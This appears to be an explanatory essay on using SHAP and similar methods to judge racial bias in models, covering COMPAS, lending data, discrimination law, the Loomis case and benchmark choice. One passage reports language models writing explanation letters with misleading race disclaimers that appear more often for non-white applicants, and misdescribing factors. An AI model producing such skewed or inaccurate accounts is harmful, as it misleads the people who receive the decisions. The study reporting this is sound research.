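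Rajamanickam takes this as evidence that SHAP understates direct discrimination. But the 0.8 describes a model that imitates lenders, while the 1.9 is an estimate of what lenders did. The model also had each neighbourhood's minority share as an input, and SHAP could have attributed part of race's effect to that input. SHAP values also depend on how one averages them. Suppose a model simply added 1.9 points for Black applicants, who make up 7.5 percent of the sample. SHAP with independent filling-in would then correctly give race about 1.8 points for a Black applicant, −0.1 for a white one, and an average size of just 0.3 across all applicants.

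The causal estimates also have problems. The data contain no credit scores, so the study inferred them, using interest rates for approved applicants and the lender's stated reasons for rejection for the others. A rejected applicant's inferred score therefore comes partly from the decision it is supposed to help explain.

The study also needs a stronger assumption than it states. It says the method works even if unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But one step of the proof equates the rejection rate among people who have certain finances with the rate that would result from giving those finances to anyone of the same race in a similar neighbourhood. That step is valid only if there are no such factors.

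Finally, the 95 percent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points. By the study's calculation, an unmeasured factor that was about 1.7 times as common among Black applicants and made rejection about 1.7 times as likely could account for the whole estimate. The study calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but these problems make that claim unjustified. The study shows more convincingly that an attribution to race, a direct effect and a total difference between groups can be very different numbers.

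### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in law

Discrimination law has two main tests. *Unequal treatment*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of race. *Unequal effect*, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. A lender accused of unequal effect could traditionally defend a rule by showing it served a business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have worked.

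The adjusted model could fail the first test, since it gives two people with the same record different scores because of race. An attribution to race could be useful evidence of this, although reading the model's formula would be better. The race-blind model could fail the second test. A court would want to know how often each group gets a high score and whether prior records predict what they are supposed to predict, and an attribution to race shows neither.

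The US federal government has largely abandoned the second test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, removed it from the main rule against credit discrimination on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The test had been in the rule since 1977. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed all agencies to stop using disparate impact.

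Other agencies have done the same. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The health department has also dropped the test (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

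The change may not last, and it doesn't apply everywhere. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued the agency over the rule on 29 October 2026. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep their own strict rules. In employment, Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so no agency can repeal it.

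None of these rules covers a judge's use of a risk score. A defendant who claimed racial discrimination would probably rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof of discriminatory purpose for such claims, so ProPublica's error rates alone wouldn't be enough.

EU law has both tests, called direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever the intention behind it, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of research on explanations and EU law says that the law is concerned with equal outcomes, which explanation methods aren't designed to show. It adds that the methods are too unstable to demonstrate that discrimination is absent.

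The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems, including systems used for credit and employment. An explanation may help someone challenge a decision, but receiving one doesn't show that the decision was lawful.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

Race was not the deciding issue in the best-known case about COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge cited the COMPAS report when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

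Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that his sentence wasn't individualized because the score relied on data about groups, and that the tool took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score if they observe certain limits, and that the score hadn't determined Loomis's sentence because other factors supported the sentence.

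The gender argument shows that little may follow from the claim that a model uses a sensitive attribute. The appeal took for granted that COMPAS used gender, so SHAP wasn't needed to establish it, but this use wasn't enough to overturn the sentence. A court might not accept the open use of race, which US law treats with much greater suspicion.

The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a decision followed a score. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Later, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Both statements could be true, and we could not learn from analyzing the tool how much the score mattered to the judge. Comparing sentences in many similar cases with and without scores would be better evidence.

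The court wrote that ProPublica's analysis and others "raise concerns" about how COMPAS's risk factors correlate with race, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. It responded by requiring a warning about the tool's limitations in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains. But Loomis's report already included a warning that scores weren't intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence.

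### How explanations affect judgements of fairness

Even if an explanation is accurate, people may draw different conclusions from it depending on its wording and their own views. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 online workers and a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. Each participant judged six predictions and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the software's method was. Everyone saw one of four kinds of explanation:

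- *Influence:* plus and minus signs showing how much each characteristic counts in the model.
- *Demographic:* the share of people with each characteristic who did or didn't reoffend.
- *Sensitivity:* which changes to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction, such as a change of race.
- *Case-based:* how many defendants with identical details had the predicted outcome.

Half the participants saw a model trained on the original data, and the others saw one trained on data the researchers altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration changed the coefficient for being Black from 0.177 to −0.036. Participants rated the original model as less fair. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Only 23 defendants in the original model's test data, about 2 percent, had such predictions, and all of them were close calls.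 The researchers deliberately showed these cases more often, so participants saw race change the prediction much more than it normally did.

The sensitivity explanations seemed to draw the most attention to race. After reading that the model would have predicted reoffending for a white defendant if the defendant had been Black, one participant wrote, "This is racial profiling". But the effect appeared only among participants who already thought it unfair to consider race. The third who considered it fair or neutral didn't rate the original model as less fair than the altered one.

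The evidence for the special effect of sensitivity explanations is weak. Each of the eight combinations of model and explanation had about 20 participants. The effect was far from significant (p = 0.66) until Dodge and colleagues added participants' views on race and on machine learning to the analysis, which lowered the p-value to 0.03. The evidence that people's prior views affect their ratings is stronger.

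Participants gave case-based explanations the lowest fairness ratings, though the differences were only marginally significant. They objected that there were too few identical defendants, or that barely half of them had reoffended. These complaints are reasonable, but they concern the uncertainty of the predictions and have little to do with race. The same model would have looked fairer if the explanation had revealed less of that uncertainty.

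*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested instead whether explanations help people notice biased predictions by models that detect hate speech. In a small study of six methods, some helped considerably, including one that removes parts of the text and records how the prediction changes. One version of gradient × input performed very differently when people used it to spot biased predictions than when the detection was automatic. The results may not apply to COMPAS, because bias is easier to notice when a model relies on the name of an ethnic group than when it relies on a column such as prior offences.

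Companies and researchers have recently begun to use language models to turn SHAP values into letters that ordinary people can read. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used five language models to generate such letters for people who had received unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. The prediction models had no access to race, sex or other protected attributes, but some of the prompts for the letters included them.

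In letters about law school admission, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added that gender and race had played no role in the decision. It did so for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 10 percent. The disclaimers also took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 15 percent of the less important factors when the prompt included race, compared with 28 percent when it didn't.

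Other errors came from applicants' details rather than their race or sex. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. Women were more likely than men to have that much experience, so their letters were wrong more often. The two most accurate language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no such differences between groups.

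The disclaimer is easy to misread, though Van den Bulck and colleagues didn't test how people react to the letters. It is true that race wasn't an input to the prediction model, but it wasn't an input to the race-blind model either, and that model gives one group an average score of 0.44 and the other 0.32.

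## Choosing the data and reporting the result

Researchers testing a new explanation method can choose from dozens of public data sets or create a synthetic one. The best choice depends on what they want to claim, and COMPAS and Communities and Crime each suit only a few kinds of claim.

### Matching the data to the claim

Simulated data are best for claims about faithfulness, because the researcher writes the formula and so knows the right answer. The usual objection is that simulated columns are too tidy. In OpenXAI's artificial data, for example, the columns are independent. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping real rows and writing only the model by hand.

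Suppose a researcher defines a model on the unnormalized Communities and Crime data that predicts 300 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, plus 20 for each percentage point of poverty. For a town with a poverty rate five points above average, SHAP with independent filling-in should attribute 100 to poverty and zero to every other column. Any credit given to the racial shares is an error, and the test includes the real correlations between race and poverty.

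Communities and Crime works well for this kind of stress test because many of its columns nearly duplicate one another. Its census columns date from 1990, so it is a poor basis for claims about American towns today.

Researchers making claims about criminal justice need current records from the place in question and help from people who know how the police and courts there produced them. Results from one place may not apply to another. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the risk tool. The COMPAS data can support claims about how one tool scored people in one county in 2013 and 2014, and are useful for reproducing earlier papers.

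### Census-based prediction tasks

Replacing COMPAS with another famous data set may not help. Fabris and colleagues point out that many papers use the German Credit data to compare men and women, although nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from them. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces a different problem in the Adult census data to the label, which records whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Only 24 percent of people did, and only 12 percent of Black people. A logistic regression is more accurate for Black people (91 percent) than overall (85 percent), mainly because it can predict a low income for nearly all of them.

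Ding and colleagues built five replacement tasks from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. All five include age, race and sex, and anyone can load them with the free Python package folktables. The table shows the national versions for 2018.

| What the model predicts | People | Input columns | Accuracy of always guessing the more common answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
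|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 10 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 19 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 21 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | 3,236,107 | 17 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 16 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The income task is probably the best general replacement for COMPAS in explanation research. Its ten columns have only 1,024 subsets, so exact Shapley values are feasible for a small model, and the columns predict the label fairly well. The address task is a poor choice because models trained on it barely beat a constant guess, so they have learned little worth explaining.

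These tasks cover only the United States, and results vary by state. When Ding and colleagues adjusted income models to predict high incomes equally often for each racial group, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A paper should therefore name the state and year it used. Ding and colleagues also say they offer the data for comparing methods, not for studying inequality.

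New survey data are still coming out, but more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) released individual records for 2024 in December 2025. According to a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, the Commerce Department barred the Bureau in June 2026 from adding random noise to its data to protect privacy. The letter says this delayed the first 2025 tables. The Bureau set a release date for those tables in October (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Announces Release Dates, Webinars, and Embargo*, 2026). It now expects to publish the tables for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates*, 2026). If the Bureau protects the 2025 individual records in a new way, they may not be fully comparable with those from earlier years.

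The Bureau had also proposed a combined question on race and ethnicity starting in 2027, with a new Middle Eastern and North African category. The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) says a later notice omitted the plan without explanation, and Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* reports that the 2027 survey won't use the new standards. Race and Hispanic origin will therefore stay in separate columns, unlike in the COMPAS data.

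### Recidivism data and other alternatives

The best-known newer recidivism data come from a forecasting competition that the US National Institute of Justice ran in 2021. They cover about 26,000 people released from prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the label records whether each person was arrested again within three years. The file is larger than ProPublica's and has more columns about each person's time under supervision. But its cases are about as old as those in COMPAS, its race column has only two values, and its label is still based on arrests. Results for people on parole also may not apply to defendants awaiting trial.

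In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 data sets in FairGround, a Python package that downloads each one from its original source and prepares it in a documented way. The table compares some of them with the Georgia data.

| Data | Rows | Sensitive columns | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia parole releases | About 26,000 | Race, sex, age | National Institute of Justice | Only two racial categories |
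| Chicago Strategic Subject List | 398,684 | Race, sex, age | City data portal | The usual label is a police risk score |
| New York police stops | 8,947 | Race, sex, age | City website, all rights reserved | Omits everyone the police didn't stop |
| US home loan applications | 2,000,000 | Race, sex | Federal regulator, licence unclear | No credit scores |
| Simulated hiring data | 2,000 | Sex | Free to reuse | Only four columns |

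Testing on several data sets is safer than looking for one perfect one. Simson and colleagues ran seven methods for reducing bias on all 44 data sets, training 5,440 models, and no method was consistently best. On the three most popular data sets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), three of the seven methods never ranked first on either of two fairness measures, but each did on at least one of the other data sets. A researcher who tested only on those three could have dismissed these methods too early. The study didn't include explanation methods, but their rankings could vary just as much across data sets.

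### The case against COMPAS as a general benchmark

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic real-world example. The labels, inputs and race column all contain errors that may differ by race, so a method that looks fairer on these data may not be fairer in practice. They also argue that a paper about a method has to show that it beats other methods, so researchers use the data to compare scores without examining the data closely. Researchers sometimes add an experiment in less than a week to satisfy reviewers, and COMPAS is convenient because it is free and has a race column. Leaving out a standard data set can get a paper rejected, so later researchers repeat even flawed experiments.

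They also object that a technical choice can imply a political position without anyone noticing. For example, some papers count "granted bail" as the good outcome, although many defendants who are granted bail can't afford it and stay in jail.

The argument about data errors is weaker for explanation methods than for the fairness methods that Bao and colleagues had in mind. A faithfulness test compares an explanation with a model, so it can work even if the model was trained on bad labels. But a test that doesn't depend on accurate records doesn't need data about real defendants, and simulated data would serve better. The risk that readers will mistake a technical result for a finding about criminal justice is at least as high for explanation papers as for fairness papers, because explanation papers often report a number for race.

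The files also name the defendants, and nobody asked for their consent, according to the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*. The datasheet records no updates since 2017, two years before Barenstein reported the 998 people wrongly kept in the data.

Bao and colleagues recommend several practices:

- Don't use criminal justice data just to show that a method works, and don't draw broad conclusions about criminal justice from them.
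- Work with criminal justice researchers, ideally those who collected the data. Getting access to better records can take months.
- As a reviewer, ask for a well-designed simulation instead of another COMPAS experiment.
- Document existing data sets, and test how methods behave when their assumptions are slightly wrong.
- Learn the field's own standards, which include a 50-item reporting list for studies of risk tools, and write "person convicted of a felony" instead of "felon".

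Many researchers haven't taken this advice. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes COMPAS and four other data sets as needing no additional cleaning. *SMITE* (2025), which tests a way of choosing examples for language model prompts, cites the critique by Bao and colleagues as its source for the COMPAS data.

### Is a disclaimer enough?

Some researchers accept the criticism and use COMPAS anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts risk scores to compromise between three measures of fairness. It builds on a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, like Chouldechova's, shows why such measures conflict when base rates differ. Because discussion of that proof centred on COMPAS, the researchers include the data set "only as a technical comparison" and say their results aren't meant as a contribution to real-world criminal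 justice.

Comparison with earlier work is a legitimate reason to reuse data, but it is less convincing here because the proof applies to any data with unequal base rates, and Zehlike and colleagues had already demonstrated their method on 100,000 simulated people.

More seriously, the rest of the paper doesn't keep to the disclaimer. It suggests in the abstract that the method could help fulfil legal duties in criminal justice. In the results section, it concludes that the COMPAS tool is too harsh on women and too gentle on men, which is a claim about a real tool and real defendants. It also criticizes the tool there for being right less than 90 percent of the time about people who score 1 or 10. This criticism assumes that a 10 means a new arrest is nearly certain, but COMPAS scores rank people against a local population, so a 10 means only that someone is in roughly the riskiest tenth.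 A collaborator who knew risk tools would probably have caught the mistake.

I think a disclaimer is enough only if every conclusion in the paper is consistent with it. One way to check is to replace "COMPAS" with "data set 1", "race" with "column A", and so on for the other columns. "The method brought the two groups' error rates closer together" would still make sense, but "The tool treats women too harshly" wouldn't, so that claim needs the kind of evidence a study of criminal justice would need.

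### A reporting checklist

Most of what a reader needs to interpret an attribution to race fits in a paragraph or a small table.

1. *File and row filter.* Different filters give different people and base rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names ProPublica's exact file in a footnote. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports 5,050 defendants, which matches neither the full two-year file nor the usual filter, and a row count alone doesn't show who was left out. Small slips are also easy to make. Simson and colleagues list 1,993 and 2,214 rows for the two versions of Communities and Crime, one fewer than the originals in each case, perhaps because software read the first row as column names.
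2. *Label.* A model of arrests and a model of COMPAS scores answer different questions. The paper should also say which value is the good outcome. One member of Bao's group, while reviewing for conferences, had several times seen papers treat "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want, because the data code it as positive.
3. *Coding of race.* *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) codes Black defendants as 1 and white defendants as 0. A comparison of only those groups leaves out 1,064 of the 7,214 people in the two-year file. For Communities and Crime, any cutoff should be in actual percentages of residents.
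4. *Columns removed.* If race gets no attribution, readers need to know whether the model ignored race or never had it as an input. They also need to know that no remaining column leaks the label.
5. *Model accuracy.* This should appear next to the accuracy of a constant guess. Logistic regression is 73.7 percent accurate on the census address task, which sounds respectable until one learns that guessing "same address" for everyone gets 73.6 percent.
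6. *Explanation settings.* For SHAP, these include the background data and how the software fills in unknown columns. For LIME, they include the kernel width and the number of altered copies. Any of them can change the attribution to race while the model stays the same.
7. *Repeated runs.* Researchers should retrain the model, rerun the explanation and report the range of results. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives averages and spreads over three runs, which is better than one but still few. If race would rank first in 70 percent of all possible runs, three runs would all put it first about a third of the time, and it would look like a certainty.
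8. *Outcomes by group.* Average scores and error rates show whether the model treats groups differently, which an attribution can't. Giving them with and without race as an input also shows what the race column contributes.
9. *The claim.* One sentence should state what the result supports and name the model and the people it covers, because many readers will remember only that sentence.

### Rewriting an overstated sentence

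Suppose a paper concludes, "SHAP shows that COMPAS is biased." If the researchers trained their own model to predict arrests, they never tested the COMPAS tool, and "biased" could refer to their model's formula, its errors or the arrests themselves. A supported version, with invented results, might be:

We trained 50 boosted-tree models to predict which of 6,216 Broward County defendants would be arrested again within two years. SHAP with independent filling-in ranked race between third and sixth of the seven columns.

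If the researchers also compared errors, they could add that, among defendants who had no new arrest, the models wrongly predicted one for, say, 30 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants.

Researchers who want to make a claim about the COMPAS tool itself don't need SHAP or a model of their own. They could report the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found between Black and white defendants. They should add that the tool's precision was similar for both groups, so that readers can decide whether to call it biased.
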